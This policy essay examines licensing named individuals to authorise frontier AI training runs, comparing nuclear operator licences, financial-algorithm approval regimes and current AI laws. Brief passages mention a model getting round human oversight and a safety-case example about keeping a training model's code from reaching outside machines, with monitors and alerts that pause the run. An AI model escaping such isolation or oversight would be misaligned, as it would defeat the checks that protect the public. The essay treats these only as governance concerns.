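A regulator could not use accident counts to judge whether an AI licence worked, because there would be too few training runs. If 10% of covered runs had a serious safety failure and licensing authorisers cut this to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 runs with licensed authorisers and 3,200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Six developers each starting four covered runs a year would take more than 260 years to reach that total.

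Simulated runs would be much quicker. The regulator could choose at random which authorisers take the course first, then give everyone plans with hidden faults. If the course raised the share of bad plans that people refused from 60% to 80%, about 80 decisions in each group would be enough to detect the change. Forty-eight authorisers making four decisions each could supply these in an afternoon or two, though the study would need somewhat more decisions because one person's decisions tend to be similar. It should also include sound plans, to check whether the course simply made people refuse more often.

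A good result would show that the course improves decisions in a simulator, and a bad one would spare everyone the effort of a course that doesn't. The regulator would learn more from either result than it can from the NRC's pass rates.

### How many people, and how long to train them

Power companies usually spend 18 months to two years training a new operator. After that, each crew typically leaves the control room to train for about one week in every five or six. Power plants have roughly 3,600 licence holders, or about 38 for each reactor.

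An AI developer would need far fewer licensed staff than a nuclear plant. If each engineer spends 36 hours a week on duty and the rest of her time on training, meetings and leave, filling one post around the clock takes 168 ÷ 36 = 4.7 people, or five in practice. Four would satisfy the limits on working hours, but one illness would leave a gap. Approvals can wait for office hours, and three more people could share them.

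| Licence holders | One developer | Six developers |
|---|---|---|
| One post on duty at all hours | 5 | 30 |
| Authorisers in office hours | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 8 | 48 |
| Total with a second post on duty at all hours | 13 | 78 |

The second post would be worth having if a developer ran two large clusters, or if tool-using runs produced more alerts than one person could handle.

Even 78 people is a small number to train, but training them for as long as reactor operators would be a mistake. If a developer releases a new leading model every six months, it will release three during an 18-month course, and the tools and tests a trainee studied at the start may no longer be in use by the end. A long course makes sense for reactor operators because their plant will probably be much the same in ten years.

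Licensing would also take scarce people away from other work. According to the NRC, 502 people sat the examination at power plants in fiscal year 2016 and about 95% passed, so new licences and promotions together came to about 13% of the present total. AI staff change jobs more often. If a quarter of 48 licence holders left each year, developers would have to train twelve replacements a year. At any time, 18 people would be in training if the course took 18 months, or three if it took three months.

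Three months is probably enough for someone who has already run large training jobs, because she would mainly be learning the limits, the law and how to respond to alerts. The short test before each covered run would cover whatever had changed since. A newcomer would first need a year or two of ordinary work on training runs, which is closer to the related experience that the reactor model requires.

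### The cost in money

The NRC estimates that the paperwork under Part 55 takes the industry 171,299 hours a year and the government 28,827. It values both at $317 an hour, the rate it charged for its professional staff in fiscal year 2024, so the yearly cost is $54.3 million for the industry and $9.1 million for the government. These figures include writing and reviewing examinations but not training. The hourly rate may be out of date, since the NRC planned a new fee rule for 2026 with fixed caps on its service fees.

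The total comes to $16,000 a year for each of about 3,950 licence holders. At that rate, licensing 48 people at AI developers would cost about $770,000 a year. But much of the work goes into running a training programme, regardless of how many people are in it. The NRC counts 94 programmes, which cost an average of $675,000 each per year. Six programmes at that average would cost about $4 million a year. The $4 million estimate is the better guide for AI, but it is probably too low because a regulator would have to revise the examination much more often.

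Salaries would cost more than paperwork. Eight people at the $1 million a year assumed earlier would cost a developer $8 million a year, which would pay for 40 hours on the 100,000-chip cluster. Six developers would spend $48 million a year. Developers already pay some of this, because they have engineers on call during large runs.

Delay could easily cost more than either. If a developer's cluster sat idle for a week because no licensed authoriser was available, the developer would lose about $34 million in computing time, more than four years' pay for all eight licence holders. The system's cost would therefore depend mostly on how quickly the examining body worked. A small developer with two authorisers could not afford the NRC's two-month wait after a failed examination.

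Suppose that salaries and paperwork together cost about $50 million a year, and that the accident a licence might prevent would do $5 billion of damage. Licensing would then pay for itself if it cut the chance of such an accident by one percentage point a year. If it prevented 7.5% of accidents, making it about as effective as the midwifery laws, the chance without licensing would have to be about 13% a year. If it prevented a third, a 3% chance would be enough. Nobody knows how likely such an AI accident is or how much licensing would reduce the risk, but $50 million is small enough that the cost to developers is not a good reason to reject the idea, though doubt about whether the licence would work is a better one.

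### Who could examine

No federal agency now has the power to license people who launch training runs. The NRC knows how to run a licensing examination, but few of its staff could judge an answer about reinforcement learning. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models, but it works with developers by voluntary agreement.

Congress would have to pass a law to license the people who launch AI training runs. Section 107 of the Atomic Energy Act can be short because the rest of the Act already gave the government control over reactors. A law on AI would have to forbid developers to start covered runs without a licence holder's approval, and require compute hosts to check for that approval. It would also have to let an agency set qualifications, hold examinations, charge fees, see developers' logs and suspend a licence immediately, with a prompt hearing afterwards.

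A state could act sooner, since states already license doctors, engineers and many others. But its licence would bind only people who worked or ran chips there, and a developer could move its authorisers elsewhere.

The industry could also set up its own examining body. David Victor, a policy professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, argued in the Los Angeles Times that self-regulation worked in nuclear power because the industry supplied the best experts. Review by people who don't know what to look for, he argued, can be worse than none. Power companies lend one another key employees, but he doubts AI companies would, because they want to keep both their people and their secrets. He thinks enough good engineers care about the problem to staff an independent body if it paid them properly.

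INPO's example supports peer review and accreditation more than private licensing, because the NRC always kept control of licensing. Live Science's Bhardwaj argues that private coordination works only with public authority behind it, and concedes that rivals could use it to form a cartel. A body controlled by a few leading developers could write an exam that suited their own systems and kept newcomers out. American antitrust law already limits this. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board run by practising dentists was not immune from antitrust law when it tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth, because the state did not actively supervise the board.

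Finance combines the two. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded private body, examines individual stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a similar standards body for AI. Congress could let such a body write and mark the authorisers' examination, and have a federal agency approve the questions, issue the licences and decide on suspensions.

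A private body could also work faster than the NRC. After an audit in 2024, the NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended that the agency find the gaps in its examination process and update NUREG-1021. The target for finishing is June 2028. An AI developer that releases a new model every six months would release about eight in that time.

Whether the examiners work for a federal agency or a private body may depend on pay. Ten examiners paid at developers' rates would cost $10 million a year, slightly more than the federal government's share of the paperwork for every reactor operator in the country. A federal agency could hardly pay such salaries under the normal civil service scale, but a private body could cover them by charging six developers less than $2 million each a year.

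## Other ways to make named people answerable for AI development

Congress would have to pass a law before anyone could license the people who authorise frontier training runs, and that may take years. Other fields already have different ways to make individuals answerable for risky decisions, and a government or developer could adopt some of these sooner. We can compare them by asking whose name goes on record, who judges that person's competence, which act the person answers for, and what the person can lose.

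### A licensed profession

The broadest proposal would license nearly everyone who builds AI for sale. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that harmful AI comes from engineers who either don't know how to build better systems or are under orders not to. She gives the example of the hundreds of AI tools that appeared in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the disease. Some were in use after four weeks, and later reviews found basic errors in how their makers had trained and tested them. She argues that such mistakes would be malpractice in a licensed profession.

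A shorter article by Sharma (2023), *Setting a Higher Bar*, describes how the profession would work. Engineers would need an accredited education and a licence. Independent bodies of engineers would write codes of conduct and technical guidelines, hear complaints, and fine or suspend people who broke the rules. Anyone harmed by bad engineering could also sue the engineer. The court would compare her work with what competent engineers normally do, so she would have a good defence if she had followed the guidelines.

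Unlike a reactor operator's licence, this one would stay with the engineer when she changed employers. She could refuse a bad instruction and resign without losing it, and her replacement would face the same professional standards. Sharma also argues that licensing companies or products strengthens existing firms, while licensed engineers could leave and start rivals. That may be true of small AI products, but it is less convincing for frontier models. A 100-day run on the 100,000-chip cluster would cost $480 million at the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, and a licence would not help an engineer raise that money.

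Sharma answers the objection that AI has no settled standards by pointing out that other professions started with crude ones, which ruled out only the worst practices. Bryan Choi, another law professor, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard while the field is so young and its members disagree. Sharma replies that this is why the field needs a profession, which would force it to mature.

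Her reply works for errors that most competent engineers would recognise, such as testing a model on its training data. It doesn't help much with deciding whether a frontier model is safe to train further. A customary standard could even do harm there, because it protects an engineer who makes the same mistake as everyone else. The operators at Three Mile Island followed their profession's accepted teaching when they cut back the cooling water.

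Critics also object that decisions about AI start with executives, not engineers. Sharma compares an AI company to a hospital, whose board sets the budget but cannot make a physician commit malpractice to meet it. The comparison works only if some engineer makes a decision like a physician's choice of treatment. In a frontier run, hundreds of engineers may each do competent work on one part without any of them deciding that the whole run is safe. A launch licence would cover that decision, which Sharma's licence might not.

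Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, which would help victims get compensation. It would also mean that a lawsuit cost the engineer little, so the main deterrent would have to be the threat of losing her licence. In a very large accident, the insurance would make little difference to the victims or the engineer, since a $5 million policy would cover a thousandth of the $5 billion in damage assumed earlier.

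### What happened to software engineers

American states have tried something similar. In June 1998 the Texas board that licenses professional engineers became the first to recognise software engineering as a separate discipline. No examination in the subject existed, so the board initially judged applicants on long experience and references.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999. Its council thought licensing was premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. The council also argued that a licence designed for civil engineers did not fit the way people build software. It argued that licensing would give the public false assurance and exclude many of the best engineers. The usual route to an engineering licence included a general examination on subjects such as thermodynamics,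 which few programmers had studied. The IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, supported licensing and helped to develop an examination in software.

The national council of state engineering boards first offered its licensing examination in software engineering in 2013. The examination had 81 candidates in its first five sittings, and the council held the last one in April 2019.

The lack of candidates for software engineering licences is only weak evidence against a launch licence. Hardly any software engineer needed a licence to keep a job, because most states let engineers work on their own employer's products without one. Under a launch licence scheme, a covered run could not start without a licence holder.

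The small number of candidates would still be a problem. On the earlier estimate, an AI examination would have about twelve new candidates a year, fewer than the average of 16 at each sitting of the software examination. Examiners normally use past results to find questions that are misleading or too hard, and they can't learn much from twelve people's results. The NRC also examines small groups, but its staff review each exam before anyone takes it. An AI regulator would need examiners who could do the same, and there may be fewer qualified examiners than candidates.

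### Approving a trading algorithm

The closest existing counterpart to an authoriser is in finance. Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a regulator must approve senior managers before they start. Staff below them whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers need a certificate that they are fit and proper, which the firm renews every year. The firm itself issues the certificate under *SYSC 27 Senior managers and certification regime*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook. According to the FCA's *The Certification Regime*, one senior manager has to answer for how well the firm certifies its staff.

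The jobs that require a certificate include approving the deployment of a trading algorithm, a program that places orders in a market without a person deciding on each one. The FCA definition covers approving a new algorithm, an amendment to an existing one, or a combination of algorithms. Using an existing algorithm in a new market counts as a new deployment. The definition also covers people who decide whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations, and those with significant responsibility for monitoring that compliance.

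The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) remained in British law after Britain left the EU. It requires a person designated by a firm's senior management to authorise each deployment or substantial update of the firm's trading software. The firm must also record what each material change to the software was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

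The person who approves a trading algorithm and the person who authorises a training run face much the same problem. Other people have usually written the program, it runs too fast for anyone to check each step, and it can harm outsiders. The approver of an algorithm has to decide beforehand, largely from test results. The European rule helps by requiring tests in a separate environment and limits on the price, value and number of orders. For a training run, the corresponding limits would cover the number of chips, the tools the model can use and its connections to outside machines.

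An approved program can still go wrong if it is installed incorrectly. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and old code on that server sent out millions of unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that no second technician had checked the installation and that no written procedure required it. An approver who read only the new program's test results could not have caught the error. She would have needed evidence that every server was running the version she had approved, which the fingerprint check in the draft launch definition is meant to provide.

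The FCA guidance also specifies who counts as an approver when several people sign off on a decision, which the draft definition left open. If they approve different aspects, they all count. If they approve the same aspect at different levels, only the most senior counts. But if the firm doesn't require the senior person to review the junior's decision in detail, both count.

Suppose a security lead signs off the isolation of a training run, a research lead signs off the plan, and a vice-president countersigns everything after reading a summary. Under the FCA's approach, all three would count as approvers. The vice-president could not escape responsibility by reading only the summary, so it would be harder to leave junior staff with the blame for things they had little control over. An AI regulator should copy this rule, though each run would then need several licence holders.

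Under the FCA's guidance, a firm has not deployed an algorithm that cannot yet generate or accept orders, for example because it is still in development. By analogy, a whole training run would count as development and need no approval. That exclusion makes sense in finance because an algorithm that cannot place orders can't lose money in the market. It fits AI training badly because a model in reinforcement learning may already be executing code on real machines. An AI rule could keep the FCA's test, which depends on what the program can do, and apply it to any run in which the model can act. It would then need a separate clause for runs in which the model cannot act but the weights would be worth stealing.

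In *Testing and deployment*, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, expects firms to have code tested by a competent team that did not write it. That would work well for AI developers. The PRA also wants firms to treat every variation of an algorithm as a new one, with its own tests and approval. ByteDance's engineers change their training code continuously, so this requirement would halt a run like theirs.

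Naming the person who gives each approval does not ensure good testing. The FCA reviewed ten algorithmic trading firms and found shortcomings in testing, deployment and compliance expertise, despite some progress since 2018 (Kirui, 2025, *UK Watchdog Puts Algo Trading Firms’ Risk Controls Under the Microscope*).

### Britain plans to drop the certificates

On 22 October 2026 the two regulators proposed to abolish the certificates, according to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). The UK government had already announced in April that it would remove them from statute. A significant majority of respondents to its consultation were in favour. Several called the certificate a formality that gave little assurance beyond the firm's own records. A small minority thought it reinforced accountability below the top level and feared that standards would diverge without it.

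*FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, reports that the regime covers about 139,000 people and that abolishing certification is expected to save £133 million a year. That is roughly £960 a person. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them into force about six months later, according to Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026).

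The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the proposed change as a large cut in the number of jobs that face enhanced checks. Senior managers would remain personally answerable, and basic conduct rules would still bind the staff who now need certificates. Firms would have to check that staff were honest and competent when appointing them and whenever there was reason to. The rule that a designated person must authorise each trading algorithm is separate from the certificates.

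For AI the cost would be trivial, since 48 certificates at £960 come to about £46,000 a year. The complaint that the certificate had become a formality is more serious. An AI developer that certified its own authorisers every year would probably come to treat certification as a formality too, and the general licence could have the same problem unless the regulator examined each developer's programme closely. British firms must also now obtain references from previous employers before certifying someone, and the National Law Review lists this among the requirements that would be dropped. Such references would be more useful to AI developers than the certificates, because they would make it harder for an authoriser dismissed for carelessness to start again at a rival.

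### Examining the people who design the algorithm

In the United States, *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons* (2016) requires anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares and certain other securities to pass an examination and register as a securities trader. The same applies to anyone who supervises that work from day to day. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that examines stockbrokers, introduced the rule because it wanted each firm to have at least one registered person who understood both the trading strategy and the code.

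Junior developers on the team normally do not have to register. Neither do the technical staff who connect the algorithm to the firm's systems and help to launch it, so the rule would not cover the technician at Knight Capital. This is the opposite of the reactor operator's licence, which covers whoever works the controls. If FINRA's rule were applied to AI, the research lead who designs a training run would have to register, but the submitter would not. Neither would an authoriser who approved runs without supervising the people who designed them.

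The examination, Series 57, mostly covers trading rules and record-keeping and does not test programming. FINRA wants the people who register to have a basic familiarity with their firm's legal obligations, so it can examine them without first settling what good programming is. The questions on law and limits in the outline examination for authorisers would work the same way, so an AI regulator could introduce that part first.

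FINRA's definition of a significant modification generally includes a change to a trading program's logic but not a change of data supplier. New data doesn't change the trading program itself, but it does change a model in training, so an AI rule that borrowed this definition would leave out the change in data that worries a regulator most.

The treatment of outside suppliers is more useful. If a firm hires another company to build an algorithm, the person who directs the supplier must register. If the firm buys an algorithm ready-made and does not significantly modify it, nobody has to register as its designer, but the person who monitors its performance must register. Similarly, if a developer's AI agents write most of its training code, the human who directs them could answer for the design, even if she wrote none of it.

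FINRA can suspend someone or bar her from working for any of its member firms. Losing registration is therefore a stronger sanction than losing a certificate that one employer issues.

### Authorised by the company, under the regulator's eye

Britain licenses nuclear sites but leaves the choice of staff to the company, subject to conditions in the site licence. *Licence Condition 12*, a January 2026 guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that this condition requires the company to ensure that only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" do work that may affect safety. Where appropriate, the company must also appoint *duly authorised persons* to control and supervise operations that may affect the plant's safety. According to ONR, Condition 26 forbids any operation that may affect safety unless suitably qualified people appointed by the company for that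 purpose are in control.

The company decides which posts need a duly authorised person and what each holder must know, including the plant's safety case. It assesses the candidate, gives her a letter of appointment that states any limits on her duties, and reassesses her periodically. ONR can insist on approving parts of this process. If ONR considers someone unfit, it notifies the company, which must stop using her as a duly authorised person.

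The British condition is close to the general licence in Part 53, since the employer examines its own staff and the regulator can overrule the employer's decision about an individual. But the British condition covers many more people. At an AI developer, it would apply to an engineer who configures the isolation for a test of hacking ability, even if she never approves a training run. A mistake in that job led to Anthropic's three breaches, and a launch licence would not cover the job.

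ONR's inspectors may also walk round the plant with a duly authorised person, ask her to explain her job, and compare her answer with the written description. An inspector of AI developers could ask an authoriser to open the last plan she approved and explain why she approved it. This would take an hour, and she could not prepare for it by memorising old questions.

The weakness is that ONR's notice goes to the person's employer and ends only her appointment there. She may also have little protection if she refuses an instruction, because the company that appointed her can withdraw the appointment. A developer could adopt the whole arrangement voluntarily, but then no regulator could declare anyone unfit. Britain can impose the condition because each nuclear company needs a site licence, whereas no AI developer needs anything similar.

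### Licensing the company or the run

Proposals to license AI developers are much more common than proposals to license their staff. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that he would set up an agency to grant and revoke licences for work above a certain level of capability. The paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed that summer, and ControlAI proposed its training licence the next year. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced model. The fine for not complying would be at least $1 million a day, about a fifth of the daily cost of the 100,000-chip cluster.

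OpenAI still calls for regulation, though not specifically for licences. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Such rules are hard to apply at the start of a training run, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. They would work better for reinforcement learning on an existing model, which the developer can test first.

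A company licence depends on whether the developer is fit to do this kind of work, including its security, testing and finances, while a run licence depends on the plan for a single run. Government specialists would read that plan before the run started and could reject it, which gives the public an outside check that no personal licence provides. Many safety problems can be fixed only by the company, and a licence gives the regulator leverage over it, as the NRC had at Peach Bottom.

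If a government could have only one of these, it should license the company. A personal licence would still help, because a regulator could hardly approve every material change to a run in progress. If engineers proposed two changes a week, a 100-day run would produce about 28, and a government office that took a week over each would always be behind. An authoriser can decide in a couple of hours. A run licence could limit the data, the tools and the total compute, and let the authoriser decide on changes within those limits, much as reactor operators work within the limits in a plant's licence.

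The authoriser would also have a licence of her own to lose, whereas a fine on the company falls mostly on its shareholders.

A government could get part of the same effect without examining anyone. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company must personally certify its financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to twenty years in prison. An application for a run licence could include a similar certification that the required tests had taken place and that the isolation had passed a live trial. Executives who fear signing something untrue have a reason to make their subordinates check it. This works well for facts but badly for predictions, because a prosecutor could rarely prove that an executive knew a model would turn out to be dangerous.

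### What AI laws require of individuals

The main AI laws do not appear to require that a training run be approved by a named person whom someone outside the company has judged competent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest in scope to the proposed licence. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the draft launch definition, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Large developers must publish a safety framework, describe their internal governance, and report serious incidents. The company pays any penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

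Under SB 53, a developer may not punish staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. In that respect the law's protection is broader than the NRC's rule, which covers reports of violations. But it applies to reporting, so to be protected, an authoriser who refused to approve a run would have to show that her refusal was also a report.

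As passed by the legislature in 2025, New York's RAISE Act required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Even under the original clause, the designated staff would have been compliance officers, who might learn of a training run only after it had started.

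The EU's AI Act requires competent individuals to oversee the use of certain finished AI systems, rather than the launch of training runs. Organisations that use high-risk systems, for example in hiring, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two such people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

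For the most capable general models, the Act's duties fall on the developer. A voluntary code of practice calls for developers to divide responsibility for serious risks between levels of the organisation, such as a board committee, the managers in charge of each risk, and an internal auditor. The developer chooses who fills these roles.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the European code. Its processes apply to covered models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal deployment, where the concern is that a model might get round human oversight. Both kinds of deployment come after a training run has started.

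China comes closest to officially recording who is answerable for AI development. Companies whose recommendation or generative algorithms could influence public opinion must register them with the internet regulator, and the filing includes the name of the person responsible for algorithm security. Chinese law also allows fines on individuals directly responsible for some violations. But the filing covers services offered to the public, so a model that a developer trained and used only internally would apparently not need one. The company also chooses the named person without any outside test of competence.

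Six American technology chiefs personally signed the White House accord of September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a chief executive who ignored it would face no legal penalty. An auditor could still help by asking each developer who had approved its largest training runs. If a developer could not answer, its board would learn that nobody was clearly responsible for them.

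### Sign-off inside the developers

Developers have their own rules about who decides. Under its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer. His duties included approving training and deployment decisions based on capability and safeguard assessments. He knew the subject and resembled an authoriser more closely than anyone designated in current law, but he had a large stake in the company's success, and no outside body could remove him for a bad decision.

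OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gave the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designated, after advice from an internal safety group. A board committee could review that decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies in the industry. It reports that the three it compared all included an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which is weaker than a commitment to it.

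The companies can rewrite these policies at any time. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

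The pause is evidence that a developer can treat launching a run as a distinct decision and refuse to do it, even at a considerable loss. But OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were inadequate and when they had become good enough. Under a launch licence, someone would have had to approve the restart in her own name, and a regulator could have read her reasons.

Safety cases could give a named person something definite to approve. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper on using safety cases for training, which applies the argument at an earlier stage than deployment.

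For a reinforcement-learning run, the broad claim might be that the model's code cannot reach outside machines. The narrower claims could be that the cluster has no open route to the internet, that the monitors would detect a new one, and that an alert would pause the run in time. The evidence for the last claim might be ten trials in which engineers opened a route on purpose and the run paused within a minute. An authoriser could check whether the trials used the current settings. She could also ask for more trials, because ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

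A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody reads. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had left more than 40% of the hazards open and missed the seriousness of the fire risk. The independent adviser had signed it off without reading the reports. A careful reader might have saved the crew, but Haddon-Cave's criticism of ten named people came three years after the crash.

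An authoriser's signature on a safety case would be worthless if she hadn't opened the evidence. The developer's document system could record what she had read and for how long, and a regulator could check a sample of those records. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation already expects a duly authorised person to demonstrate knowledge of her plant's safety case, so an inspector could similarly question an authoriser about hers. Without a regulator, the developer's board or auditor would have to make these checks and be willing to tell the company that its own approver had not read the evidence.

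The table sets these arrangements beside the reactor operator's licence and the launch licence sketched earlier.

| Arrangement | Person on record | Who judges competence | Act covered | What the person can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator licence (United States) | Operator or senior operator | The NRC | Working the controls, or directing that work | The licence, and in serious cases the right to work in the industry |
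| Sharma's licensed profession | Every engineer who builds commercial AI | A licensing body of engineers | Building the product | The licence, and damages that insurance may cover |
| British certificate for trading algorithms (due to end in 2027) | Each approver | The employer, every year | Deploying or amending an algorithm | The certificate; the FCA can also fine or ban |
| FINRA registration | Lead designers, developers and their supervisors | FINRA, by examination | Designing or significantly changing an algorithm | The right to work for any member firm |
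| British licence condition 12 | Duly authorised person | The employer, though ONR can declare her unfit | Controlling and supervising operations that affect safety | The appointment |
| Company or run licence for AI | Nobody, unless an officer must sign | The government judges the company or the plan | Training or deployment | Nothing, unless a false signature is a crime |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | Publishing a framework and reporting incidents | Nothing; the company pays |
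| Chinese algorithm filing | Person responsible for algorithm security | The employer | Offering a service to the public | Money, for some violations |
| Developer's own sign-off | An executive or safety officer | The developer | Whatever its policy covers | The post |
| Launch licence for AI | Authoriser, and the person on duty | A public body, by examination | Starting or materially changing a covered run | The licence, at every developer |
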